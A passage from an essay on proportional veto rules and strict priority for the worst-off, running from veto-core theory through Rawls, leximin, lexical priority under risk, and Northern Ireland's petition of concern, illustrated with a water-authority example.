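| 5 | More than 1/5 | 9 |

When *k* is below 5, an option that every member of a group ranks last gets points only from voters outside the group, at most one from each. Each member has *k* vetoes to use against it, so a majority can exclude its shared last choice even at *k* = 1. Raising *k* from 4 to 5 changes neither figure.

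A simple case reaches the figure of 9. Eighty voters are located at a, and twenty are halfway between a and c and rank c first. Three other options are far from everybody. The 80 voters are 0.8 of the electorate and prefer only a, 0.2 of the options, to c. These shares add up to 1, and the voters could block c only if the sum were greater than 1. If a and c are two units apart, the voters' total distance is 180 to c and 20 to a, a ratio of 9.

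The three useless options keep c in the core, which is the same problem as with the drained reservoir. Veto by consumption would choose a if the voters agreed on the order of the useless options, because everyone would eat those first. The bound is a worst case, and ordinary losses can be much smaller. In the water example, choosing B instead of C gives up 1.6 million of 11.5 million a year.

Total cost is only one possible measure. If we measure cost by the voter farthest from the winner, the bound is 3 at every value of *k*, so the extra protection does not give the worst-placed person a better guarantee. If we measure it by the median voter, the bound is 5 at *k* = 1, and there is no bound at higher values. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave open why protection that is clear from the rankings does not appear in the cost measures that seem to favour minorities.

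The core can also select an option that few people like. Kondratev and Ianovski give an example with five voters and six options, in which two voters rank b first and two rank it second. The fifth ranks it last and can block it, because with six options each of the five voters can block one. The core contains only a, which no voter ranks higher than third and two rank fifth. Kondratev and Ianovski also prove more generally that a rule that always chooses from the core can't always choose an option that most voters rank first, even when there is one. One objection should be enough to block b if it is a food contaminated with mercury, but if the fifth voter simply dislikes it, the other four lose a great deal for little reason.

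At the other end of the scale, *k* = 1 also has a flaw, because it can select an option even when every voter prefers the same alternative to it. Suppose one voter ranks x over a over b over y, and another ranks y over a over b over x. Neither a nor b has a first-place vote, so neither has any weight, and the rule declares all four options tied. This makes b a winner even though both voters prefer a to b.

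*Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) removes such winners by adding a tiny weight to every option. The two voters together can then block option b, and each can block the other's favourite, so option a is the only winner. The added weight has to be smaller when there are more voters, because a fixed amount can raise the distortion. If the weight is small enough, the distortion stays at 3.

### Approval ballots, packages and rankings

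A rule for ranked ballots can give bad results when voters only say which options they approve. In *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025) give an example with options a, b, c and d, and three voters who approve {b, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Turning these ballots into rankings by breaking ties arbitrarily may lead the voters to block d, c and b respectively, leaving only a, which nobody approved.

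Their alternative gives a group more blocking power when its members approve more options. If each member approves at least a share *s* of the options, and the group makes up more than 1 − *s* of the voters, at least one member should approve the winner. No rule can guarantee this to smaller groups, and Halpern and colleagues found a scoring rule that guarantees it for every value of *s* at once. Ordinary approval voting protects only groups larger than 1/(1 + *s*) of the voters. At *s* = 1/2, the threshold is 50% under the scoring rule and 67% under approval voting.

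With the three parties counted equally, a village that approves D, A and B has *s* = 3/4 and needs more than a quarter of the votes. It has a third, so C cannot win. If it approved only D, it would need more than three-quarters. A group therefore gets more protection by objecting to fewer options, which discourages it from objecting to everything it dislikes. Its members can approve different options, as long as they all reject the same one.

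However, the villagers' group is still so small that, when the authority counts people, the guarantee would cover them only if they approved more than 98% of the plans.

Groups often adopt several things at once, such as a set of rules. In *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026) contrast a buffet with a university department that adopts ten binding guidelines for supervising PhD students. At a buffet, people need to find something they like and can ignore the rest. Everyone in the department has to follow all ten guidelines, so it matters more that no group of members has to accept too many guidelines it opposes.

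Their version of the core limits that number. For example, if a group chooses two options out of five and a strict majority ranks y1 and y2 above x1 and x2, the chosen package can't include both x1 and x2. Repeatedly choosing an option from the ordinary core and removing it from the list produces a package that meets this condition. Checking whether a given package meets it is much harder, and no known method does so quickly in every case.

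A limit on numbers may be the right protection against guidelines that are merely annoying, but it is too weak if a single item in the package could ruin somebody's water supply.

Sometimes the group needs a complete ranking, perhaps in case its first choice proves unworkable. In *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, Micha and Kizilkaya (2026) give a group less power to object to an option the lower it stands in the ranking. In the water example, with the parties counted equally, the village can keep C out of first place but not out of second, so the order B, C, A, D is acceptable. If an engineering problem then ruled out B, the authority would move on to C, and the village would face the 5% risk.

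Micha and Kizilkaya also propose a stronger condition, which limits how many options from a set the group opposes can appear near the top. A group may be able to keep each of several options from ranking too high but still be unable to stop them from filling the top places together.

### Wind farms and nuclear waste

People who have applied the core to real disputes have mostly used it to look for compromises before anyone makes a binding decision. Kondratev and Ianovski report that Gamboa and Munda used it to compare sites for a wind farm. Gamboa and Munda begin their article, *The problem of windfarm location*, by observing that such sites always cause local conflict, despite wind energy's green image. Some residents object to the land use and the effect on the view or tourism, while others hope for income and development.

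Gamboa, Munda and Russi (2005), in *Tackling Local Conflicts Caused by Renewable Energy Sources*, describe this type of study. The researchers identify the groups involved, use interviews and questionnaires to find out what they want, and draw up a list of options. They then score each option on several criteria without converting everything into money.

In one of their cases, a park administration already had a veto before the study began. Some farmhouses in the Montseny natural park in Catalonia had no electricity. The mayor of one municipality and most of the owners and residents there wanted to extend the grid, but the park administration refused because the power lines would have required clearing a strip of forest and could have caused fires. It preferred solar panels, although they would have cost a total of 1.3 million euros for 14 households, compared with 0.7 or 0.8 million for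 the grid.

Rationed vetoes would have shifted power away from the park administration. The three options were two grid routes and solar panels, and the study treated the park administration, the owners and the residents as three groups. If each group had counted equally, the park administration could not have blocked any option alone, while the owners and residents could together have blocked the panels. This would have been fairer to the people who lived there. But the forest and its birds had no vote, and the park administration's veto, which rationing would have removed, was their strongest protection.

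In *Socio-technical multi-criteria evaluation of long-term spent nuclear fuel management strategies*, Diaz-Maurin, Yu and Ewing (2021) use a proportional veto for the opposite purpose, to give local people more power. In the United States, spent fuel remains at dozens of sites, including some where the reactor has closed, because there is no permanent place to put it. Diaz-Maurin and colleagues argue that local communities and tribes have had no real power to negotiate over where it goes. States take no part in the negotiations either, so they tend to use their legal powers to block whatever others propose.

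One part of their method ranks the strategies on technical and social criteria. Another records how each strategy would affect each party, in words such as "good" or "very bad", and identifies coalitions of parties with similar assessments. A coalition can then veto a share of the strategies proportional to its share of the parties. The veto is meant to eliminate extreme strategies that only a few parties would accept. Diaz-Maurin and colleagues illustrate the method with data from the closed San Onofre plant in California, to prepare for discussions with the people concerned.

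Communities living beside stranded fuel are harmed by the default, which is to leave the fuel where it is, so a veto over new proposals would not help them. But if the default is listed as one of the options, a large enough coalition can use a rationed veto to eliminate it.

How large the coalition has to be depends on who counts as a party. Suppose there are five strategies and ten parties, including three local communities and five federal agencies. The communities together can block one strategy. If the analyst treats the five agencies as a single party, there are six parties, and the communities can block two strategies.

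## Strict priority for the worst-off: Rawls, leximin and their critics

Under rationed vetoes, a group's veto power depends on its size, so 200 villagers among 10,200 people get almost none. In John Rawls's theory of justice, a group's claim depends on how badly off its members are, regardless of its size. The theory uses strict priority in two places.

Rawls ranks his two principles of justice in strict order. The first, which protects equal basic liberties such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, comes before the second, which regulates economic inequality. Rawls holds that a society that can establish these liberties effectively may not give some of them up for greater wealth. A society that cannot do so may restrict them, but only as far as it must to reach the point where it can lift the restrictions.

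Rawls also applies strict priority within his economic principle, the "difference principle". Once a society has secured equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity, this principle requires it to arrange inequalities so that they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. For example, it is just for entrepreneurs to have better prospects than unskilled workers only if reducing the entrepreneurs' prospects would make the workers even worse off.

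### The veto of those who gain least

Rawls asks what principles people would choose in an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, talents and aims in life. Nobody there can reasonably expect more than an equal share or has a reason to accept less, so they begin by dividing liberties, opportunities, income and wealth equally. Rawls assumes that they are not envious, so they would allow inequalities that leave everyone better off than equal division would. But because everyone starts from an equal share, he writes, "those who benefit least have, so to speak, a veto". People who gain more must do so on terms they can justify to those who gain least, and Rawls derives the difference principle from this requirement.

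A veto alone does not lead that far. Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and four possible economic arrangements, with incomes in thousands.

| Arrangement | Less advantaged | More advantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 10 | 10 |
| High taxes | 20 | 30 |
| Medium taxes | 16 | 50 |
| Low taxes | 9 | 90 |

If the less advantaged can insist on equal division, they will block low taxes, under which they would get 9. Medium taxes give them more than equal division does, so their veto leaves both medium and high taxes available, whereas the difference principle requires high taxes.

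In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) finds the same gap in Rawls's later defence of the difference principle. Rawls pictured a society moving away from equality step by step as long as everyone gained, and stopping when any further step would help one group at the other's expense. Otsuka objects that the order of the steps is arbitrary. The arrangements correspond to different tax rates, and a society need not start from the highest rate and lower it gradually. If it first compares equality with medium taxes, it will find that everyone gains from moving to medium taxes, and a later move to high taxes would then hurt the more advantaged. Otsuka still accepts the principle, but defends it by looking at how much better or worse off particular people could have been.

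Real groups in this position would have to bargain. The less advantaged could refuse medium taxes in the hope of getting high ones, and the more advantaged could refuse them in the hope of getting low ones. Rawls excludes bargaining because nobody behind the veil of ignorance knows which group they will belong to. His veto therefore belongs to a position in society, and no actual person exercises it. He also denies the better-off any veto over benefits for the least favoured.

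Rawls has a second argument, based on the "maximin" rule for choices under uncertainty, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, the worst results of three decisions are a loss of $700, a loss of $800 and a gain of $500, so maximin selects the third. It would do so even if it were almost certain that the second decision would bring $1,400 and the third only $800. Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a poor rule. He thinks it makes sense when people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and might otherwise face results they could hardly accept. He argues that the original position has all three features. The water authority's choice has only the last, because its engineers can estimate the village's risk and the farms care a great deal about extra water.

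### Leximin and the axioms behind it

Maximin treats two outcomes as equal if the worst-off person fares equally well in both, even when everybody else is much better off in one of them. Rawls breaks such ties with what he calls the lexical difference principle, usually known as leximin. He expected the tie-breaking to matter little in practice, because an arrangement that greatly benefits the better-off will nearly always leave some way to help the worst-off too.

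Leximin compares two outcomes for the same *n* people by listing their welfare levels in each outcome from lowest to highest. The better outcome is the one with the higher level at the first position where the lists differ. For example, (3, 6, 6) is better than (3, 5, 9) because the lists first differ at the second position, where 6 is higher than 5. The worst-off person may be different in each outcome.

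Leximin therefore requires comparing who is worse off than whom, but not measuring how much anyone gains or loses. The veto theorems about rankings don't allow such comparisons, so they don't apply to leximin.

Peter Hammond (1976), in *Equity, Arrow's Conditions, and Rawls' Difference Principle*, introduced the condition at the centre of the case for leximin. Suppose two people disagree about two outcomes, everyone else is equally well off in both, and one of the two people is worse off than the other in either outcome. Hammond's equity condition requires the group to side with the worse-off person. In symbols, if

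*u*ᵢ(y) < *u*ᵢ(x) < *u*ⱼ(x) < *u*ⱼ(y),

then x is at least as good as y. Two further conditions are anonymity, under which it makes no difference who has which level of welfare, and the strong Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses. Leximin is the only complete and transitive ranking of welfare lists that satisfies all three.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, derived leximin from different conditions. They allowed comparisons of welfare levels but not of gains and losses, and required the group to ignore people whom a choice does not affect. Combined with anonymity, independence and the strong Pareto principle, these conditions leave only leximin and its mirror image, which gives strict priority to the best-off. A very weak equity requirement is then enough to exclude the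 mirror image.

Applying Hammond's condition repeatedly removes any limit on how much others may lose so that the worst-off person can gain, although the condition sounds modest because it settles only disputes between two people.

| Step | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 31 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 24.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 17.6 |
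| 3 | 1.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10.9 |

At each step, the worst-off person gains 0.3 and one better-off person loses 7. By Hammond's condition, each row is at least as good as the one before it, so by transitivity the last row is at least as good as the first. Overall, one person has gained 0.9 and three people have lost a total of 21. The argument still works if a million people lose, as long as the worst-off person's gains are small enough that they remain the worst off.

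In the water authority's case, suppose each villager has 20,000 a year under plan D and everyone else has 30,000. The table subtracts each villager's expected loss and divides the joint gains equally among the other 10,000 people.

| Plan | Each villager | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| D | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| A | 19,750 | 30,100 |
| B | 19,500 | 31,000 |
| C | 7,500 | 31,400 |

Leximin selects D. Compared with B, D spares each of 200 people an expected loss of 500 and costs each of 10,000 people 1,000. Leximin would still select D if only one villager stood to lose and the loss were one unit of currency.

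If the villagers began with 40,000 instead, they would be better off than everyone else under D, A and B, and leximin would choose B, even though the plan would endanger the village's water just as much. Leximin protects the worst-off people, who may not be the people a decision could hurt most.

### Harsanyi, Arrow and Hart

The economist John Harsanyi, who had used a veil of ignorance before Rawls did, thought strict priority gave absurd results. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash, so a person who follows maximin stays in New York. In another example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and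 would gain only a few months. Under strict priority, the doctor must treat the patient with cancer, who is worse off.

Rawls had already considered a similar objection. He admits it seems extraordinary that the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He also describes a choice between one option that pays 0 or *n* and another that pays 1/*n* or 1. Maximin always selects the second, even when *n* is a million and the second option guarantees only a millionth. Rawls agrees that this choice must become irrational once *n* is large enough.

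Rawls answers that the difference principle applies to a society's basic institutions, where such choices do not arise. In a society with equal liberties, open careers and competition, high earnings mostly cover the costs of training or attract people to demanding work, and some of the benefit reaches the worst-off. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he added that the principle is not meant to tell doctors how to treat patients. Harsanyi replied that basic moral principles should not change with the number of people involved.

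Harsanyi held that a person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the principles with the highest average welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* summarizes a theorem in which he derived a form of utilitarianism from impartiality, expected utility theory and the condition that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects. Each of these assumptions looks mild on its own, as Hammond's do, but together they lead to utilitarianism rather than leximin.

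Kenneth Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, noted that some medical treatments might keep very ill people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that would make everyone else poor. If the very ill are the worst-off, strict priority seems to require these treatments.

Rawls can avoid this conclusion because he measures advantage by income, wealth and other "primary goods", which do not include health. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, he later specified that the least advantaged are people who cooperate fully and take an active part in society. This limits how much others must give up by excluding many of the people who most need protection. Arrow had given the example of a haemophiliac who needs $4,000 of treatment a year but, measured by income, is no worse off than a healthy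 person with the same earnings. A prosperous village with a fragile water supply would likewise not count as badly off.

In *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1973) criticized the priority of liberty over wealth. He argued that liberties conflict. For example, a debate needs rules about who may speak when, and we can't choose those rules by asking which gives the most liberty. Hart also doubted that everyone behind the veil of ignorance would put liberty first, since some might give up certain political rights for a time in return for much greater prosperity. Those who would always refuse this trade seem to hold a particular ideal of active citizenship.

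In response, Rawls required an adequate set of liberties instead of the most extensive set possible, and he grounded their priority in people's interest in being able to revise their own aims. The first change is an improvement for anyone writing a priority rule, because people can achieve an adequate amount of liberty, just as they can meet a 1% limit on risk. The second states the ideal that Hart had detected more openly, but someone who doesn't share that ideal can still reject it.

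### What the institutional reply means for a single decision system

Rawls's reply to Harsanyi does little to justify strict priority in a system that makes only one kind of decision. The reply relies on taxes, schools and markets to pass some of the gains at the top down to the bottom, and a water authority that only opens and closes gates has none of these. Its engineers can also vary a plan in steps as small as they like, so they will meet the trade-offs that Rawls set aside as abstract. If strict priority is acceptable only because a whole society rarely faces such choices, it is unsuitable for a system that must make them every week.

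Applying the priority to the authority's rules instead of its individual decisions looks more promising. The designer could choose the rules by how the worst-off fare under them over many years, and let those rules settle each case. A rule that compensated the village for its losses could leave the villagers better off than one that always chose D.

But compensation can also remove the protection. If the authority could transfer money freely and without waste, leximin applied to expected incomes would equalize them and choose the plan with the largest total. Everyone would have about 30,775 a year under B and about 30,931 under C, so leximin would choose C. The villagers would then live with a 5% yearly risk of losing their water in exchange for a large payment.

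Rawls's two priorities differ most here. The difference principle concerns income and wealth, which people can redistribute, while the priority of liberty forbids exchanging a liberty for money. A loss that its victims cannot recover is more like a loss of liberty than a loss of income. A designer who wants to protect the village's water, and not just its income, needs to rank the water separately in the order of priorities.

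### When any chance of harm counts

A rule that gives strict priority to preventing one harm must also say how to treat a risk of that harm. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers: any chance of the top-ranked harm outweighs all lesser goods, only certain harm does, or only a chance above some threshold does. If only certain harm counts, the priority almost never applies. The other two answers raise more interesting problems.

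Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, discusses the view that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one innocent person's death. Suppose a short drive to buy a friend some painkillers has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing somebody. If avoiding any chance of death comes first, the driver must stay at home, even if the trip could cure a billion people's headaches. Courts could not punish anyone either, because there is always some chance that a defendant is innocent. A water authority would have to spend 10 million a year to cut the risk of a death in a village from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million, even though that would reduce the expected loss by only 5 a year.

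Representing death as infinitely bad creates a further problem. Smith describes a doctor with three drugs that all cure a fatal disease, but whose chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and 1 in 10 million. Any positive chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so the three drugs rank equally. Scoring deaths and headaches on separate scales, and comparing headaches only when the expected deaths are equal, ranks the drugs correctly but still forbids the drive.

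### When only chances above a cut-off count

A cut-off permits the drive, but acts that it permits individually can together amount to a forbidden one. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) illustrates this with two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. The example assumes a moral theory that permits killing a skier who is doing this on purpose but absolutely forbids killing one who is doing it unknowingly.

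Suppose the cut-off for the chance of shooting an innocent person is 10%, and each skier, independently, has an 8% chance of being unaware of the danger. Shooting either one alone is permitted, but shooting both is forbidden, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or 15.4%. Judging each shot separately would permit both, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a good enough marksman might hit both skiers with one bullet. It would be strange to allow shooting them with two bullets but not with one.

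Criminal trials raise the problem on a larger scale. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is at most 0.01%, a thousandth of the same 10% cut-off. After 1,054 convictions at that level of risk, the chance that at least one of the people convicted is innocent exceeds 10%. After a million, about 100 of them will be innocent.

Six separate projects that each expose the village to a 0.2% risk would all pass a 1% limit, but together they would create a yearly risk of about 1.2%. A limit on each decision therefore gives the farms an incentive to divide a project that would exceed the limit into six smaller ones that pass.

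One reply, by Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008), applies the cut-off to each person at risk and ignores the chance that someone will be harmed. This permits shooting both skiers and allows courts to function. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier could end a war in several ways. One has a 10.1% chance of killing a single innocent person. Another destroys one of ten cities, chosen at random, and is certain to kill a million innocent people. With a cut-off of 10% per person, the soldier may destroy the city but may not take the first option. The reply also doesn't help the village, because the same 200 people bear the risk of all six projects.

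A limit on the *total* risk would stop the farms from dividing up their project. Huemer objects that what one may do would then depend on what has already happened, so a jury might need stronger proof because its members had convicted somebody before. This objection is serious for juries, which judge different defendants, but weaker for a water authority, where all the risks fall on the same people and the managers can plan the year's projects together. The managers would still need a fair way to share out the permitted risk, or whoever applied first would use it up.

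Choosing the cut-off is also difficult. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives one from the principle that nobody should choose an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. His example is a person who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a football game. If keeping a promise ranks above every ordinary good and breaking one ranks below them all, the principle requires the person to help paint once the chance of having promised reaches 50%. This cut-off is no longer arbitrary, but it is far too high for the village, where Plan C's risk is only 5%.

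### Ignoring remote risks

Chad Lee-Stronach (2018) proposed keeping strict priority but ignoring very unlikely outcomes. Smith shows that the result can depend on how one describes the outcomes. If ten of 10 million identical pills are poisoned and the rest cure headaches, the chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is 1 in a million. A rule that ignores chances below 1 in 5 million would count that risk. But if someone lists each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of 1 in 10 million, and the rule ignores all ten. If someone lists every pill separately, the rule ignores every outcome and gives no answer.

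Smith's solution is to ignore an outcome only when it is *abnormal*, meaning it would call for a special explanation if it happened. A fatal accident on a short drive by a sober driver in a car in good condition would call for such an explanation, but picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some would not, however finely one divides the possibilities.

This makes the rule stable, but it can treat equally likely harms very differently. Suppose only one of the 10 million pills is poisoned. Handing over a pill is then exactly as likely to kill as the drive, yet only the pill's danger counts under the rule. In the village case, a failure that required only a dry summer would count but one that required sabotage would not, even if both were equally rare. The authority would again have to forbid any plan with a slight risk from the weather.

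### Weights and guaranteed minimums

Huemer's preferred solution is to replace strict priority with large but finite weights. If a harm has weight *W*, a chance *p* of it has weight *p* × *W*. Suppose a death counts as much as 5 million headaches. A 1 in 10 million chance of death then counts as half a headache, so the friend can have the painkillers. The drawback is that slightly more than 5 million headaches would outweigh a certain death.

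Capping the total value of lesser goods avoids that problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify an act with up to a 10% risk of doing so.

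The skier case illustrates the drawback of this. Suppose saving ten people is worth 90, saving twenty is worth 99, and an 8% chance of killing an innocent person counts as −80. Shooting either skier alone is then worthwhile, but shooting both is not, because it counts as −160 and saves lives worth only 99. Once the first ten people are safe, saving the second ten adds only 9, which the second ten could reasonably resent. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proves a related result: if some amount of an important good is better than any amount of a trivial one, then, given modest further assumptions, comparisons between outcomes cannot always ignore people whom the choice does not affect.

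Weights can also favour people who are worse off. Every gain counts, but it counts for less the better off its recipient already is. Rawls describes this as a less egalitarian view that may at first seem more plausible. One simple version adds up the logarithms of people's incomes, so a 10% rise has the same value for everyone.

The main alternative is to choose the arrangement with the highest average income among those that guarantee everyone a minimum income. Otsuka notes that Rawls considered this the strongest rival to the difference principle. In the tax example, setting the minimum at 15 would lead to medium taxes.

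| Rule applied to expected incomes | Plan chosen | Plan chosen if C's joint gain were 17 million |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | C | C |
| Leximin | D | D |
| Largest sum of logarithms | B | C |
| Minimum of 15,000 each, then largest sum | B | B |

With the original figures, weights and a minimum both lead to B. They differ when the gain from C rises above about 16 million, because a large enough benefit to the other 10,000 people can outweigh the villagers' loss under weights but not under a minimum. However, the minimum offers no protection above its own level, so a plan that reduced every villager to 15,001 would pass if it raised the total at all. Weights would count all of that loss against the plan.

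The authority could combine the two by first excluding plans with a risk to the village's water above 1%, and then using weights to choose among the rest. Stating the limit as a risk also prevents the authority from using payments to get around it. If the limit were an income minimum, paying each villager 10,000 would lift them to 17,500 under C and make the plan acceptable again.

A minimum may also be impossible to meet. Suppose a drought raises the village's risk to 1.5% under D, 1.6% under A, 1.7% under B and 6.5% under C. If the authority must then get as close to 1% as possible, strict priority returns and it has to choose D. The farms and the town lose 10 million a year to make the village's risk 0.2 points lower than under B. If the limit no longer applies, choosing the option with the largest sum could again lead to C.

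## Northern Ireland's petition of concern: a veto with no test of what it covers

Northern Ireland's Assembly limits a veto by requiring signatures, rather than by restricting its subject as a limit such as "risks above 1%" does. If 30 members sign a "petition of concern" about a coming vote, the measure can pass only with support from both of the region's main communities. The signers do not have to show that the measure threatens either community.

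The petition dates from the Belfast (or Good Friday) Agreement of 1998, which largely ended three decades of violence between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Unionists had governed alone for about fifty years, and nationalists wanted protection against a return to that. The petition resembles Lijphart's mutual veto but is not restricted to vital interests.

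### From a signature to a veto

Under the original rule in the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, when 30 members petition the Assembly "expressing their concern about a matter", the vote on that matter requires cross-community support. The Act does not define concern or list the subjects a petition can cover.

Cross-community support depends on how members label themselves. Each member registers as unionist, nationalist or other on taking a seat, and nobody checks whether the label is accurate. In 2001, three members of the Alliance Party, which normally designates as other, temporarily became unionists so that the Assembly could elect a First Minister.

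After a petition, a measure can pass in either of two ways, as agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* explains:

1. Most of the members voting support it, including most of the unionists and most of the nationalists.
2. At least 60% of the members voting support it, including at least 40% of the unionists and 40% of the nationalists.

For example, on 12 January 2026 the Northern Ireland Assembly voted on a motion supporting a request for Northern Ireland's politicians to have observer status in the European Parliament. The Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026) record the votes.

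| Members | Voting | In favour | Share | Needed by the first route | Needed by the second route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83 | 50 | 60.2% | Over 50% | 60% |
| Nationalist | 34 | 34 | 100% | Over 50% | 40% |
| Unionist | 33 | 0 | 0% | Over 50% | 40% |
| Other | 16 | 16 | 100% | No requirement | No requirement |

The motion reached 60% overall but failed because it needed at least 14 unionist votes and had none.

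Members who designate as other count towards the total, but a measure needs no minimum share of their votes. Unlike unionists and nationalists, they therefore cannot block what the rest of the Assembly wants. If 20 of the 33 unionists had voted against the motion and everyone else for it, it would have failed with 76% support. If all 16 members designated as other had been the only ones to vote against it, it would have passed.

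Members who are neither unionist nor nationalist can still sign petitions. In The Detail's *Petition of concern*, the Green Party leader Steven Agnew said that he had signed four when he was his party's only Assembly member, and that this had helped him change welfare reforms that would have hurt thousands of people. His signature helped to force a cross-community vote, but only unionists or nationalists could then defeat a measure that most members supported.

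### The check that the Assembly did not apply

The Belfast human rights organisation CAJ (2018) argues that the Assembly has never operated the petition as the Agreement intended. On CAJ's reading, a petition on a key decision should lead to a special committee, which reports on whether the decision meets equality requirements, including the European Convention on Human Rights. The Assembly could skip this step only by a cross-community vote. CAJ mainly blames the Assembly's standing orders, its rules of procedure, for the failure.

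The Act gave the Assembly room to avoid the check. It requires standing orders to provide that a matter "may be referred" to the committee, which permits an examination without clearly making one mandatory. The committee's job was to report, so its findings might not have stopped a petition. Even so, signers with no argument about rights would have had to defend their veto against a public report stating that they had none.

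Without that step, a petition goes straight to a vote. The Act does not require a court to decide whether a community's interests are at stake, as Bosnia and Herzegovina does for one of its vetoes.

### Heavy use between 2011 and 2016

The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* counted 115 petitions in the 2011–16 term of the Assembly, which meets on the Stormont estate in Belfast. They concerned only 31 separate bills and motions, because members often petitioned against several amendments to the same bill. Fourteen pieces of legislation accounted for 84% of the petitions, about seven each. So 31 is a better guide than 115 to how many measures the parties disputed.

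The previous term had a similar pattern. In the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Official Report (Hansard)*, Assembly researchers attribute most of the 17 unionist petitions of 2010–11 to two bills, one on caravans and one on justice.

In the 2011–16 term, members used petitions of concern on subjects including welfare reform and same-sex marriage. They also used them three times when politicians faced reprimands. It is hard to see how protecting a colleague from a reprimand safeguards a community, but the rule allowed it.

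Members of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), then the largest party, signed 86 of the 115 petitions. The DUP had 38 of the 108 seats, so it could reach the required 30 signatures on its own.

### The vote on same-sex marriage

On 2 November 2015, the Assembly voted by 53 to 52 for a motion calling for same-sex marriage. It was the fifth such vote and the first to produce a majority in favour. The motion failed, however, because the DUP had filed a petition. Most unionists voted against the motion, so it did not meet the first route's requirement for a majority of unionists. Its 50.5% support was also well short of the 60% that the second route requires.

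Probably the best argument for counting the petition as protection for a community is that Lijphart's idea of vital interests includes religion, and many DUP supporters opposed same-sex marriage on religious grounds. But letting same-sex couples marry would not have altered anyone's existing marriage or required unionists to abandon their beliefs. Unionist parties had also won just over half the seats in 2011, so they were not a small group that lost every vote.

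Same-sex couples had much more at stake. They were a minority too, but the rules recognize only unionists and nationalists as communities with a right to block, and many gay people belong to one of them. A safeguard for unionists and nationalists therefore helped to keep same-sex couples from gaining a right.

A petition of their own would not have helped same-sex couples, because the law already excluded them from marriage. The UK Parliament changed the law in 2019, when the Assembly was not sitting, and same-sex couples could marry from early 2020.

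### The changes of 2020 and 2022

The five main parties returned to government together in January 2020 under a deal called *New Decade, New Approach*. They promised to use petitions only in exceptional circumstances and as a last resort, and under the deal petitions were not to apply to motions without legal or procedural effect. The UK government undertook to report every six months on how members used petitions, and Lewis (2022) presented the fourth report to Parliament in *Petition of Concern Mechanism*.

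Parliament put several of the reforms into law in 2022. The new text of the rule, *Petitions of concern*, still requires 30 signatures, but they can no longer all come from one party. The signers must include, for example, members of two different parties, or a party member and an independent. A 14-day consideration period then delays the vote, and 30 members must confirm the petition on the day after the period ends.

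According to MDWiki's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022*, the Act also stops members from petitioning about another member's conduct or about the second-stage vote on a bill's general principles. They can still petition against amendments and the final vote.

These changes prevent some misuse, including petitions against reprimands, but members can still petition when no vital interest of a community is threatened. The two-party rule would barely have affected the 2015 petition. The DUP had 38 members and would have needed only one signature from outside the party, which another unionist could have provided.

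The promise about motions without legal effect has been even weaker. In January 2026, according to *O'Toole* (2026), a statement by the nationalist Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), the Principal Deputy Speaker confirmed that the Assembly had not yet adopted the standing orders needed for the reforms. The petition against the motion on European observer status went ahead even though the motion was not binding.

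### Three petitions in a year

The Assembly returned in February 2024 after a two-year DUP boycott. Since then, members have successfully used at least three petitions, all led by unionists and all between December 2025 and November 2026.

The first was the petition on observer status, which agendaNi describes as the first successful petition since November 2015. All 32 members who confirmed it were unionists, 25 of them from the DUP. The veto had little practical effect. The blocked motion would also have supported a European Commission office in Belfast, and later the same day the Assembly voted 47 to 29 for a separate motion for a European Union office there, which nobody had filed a petition against.

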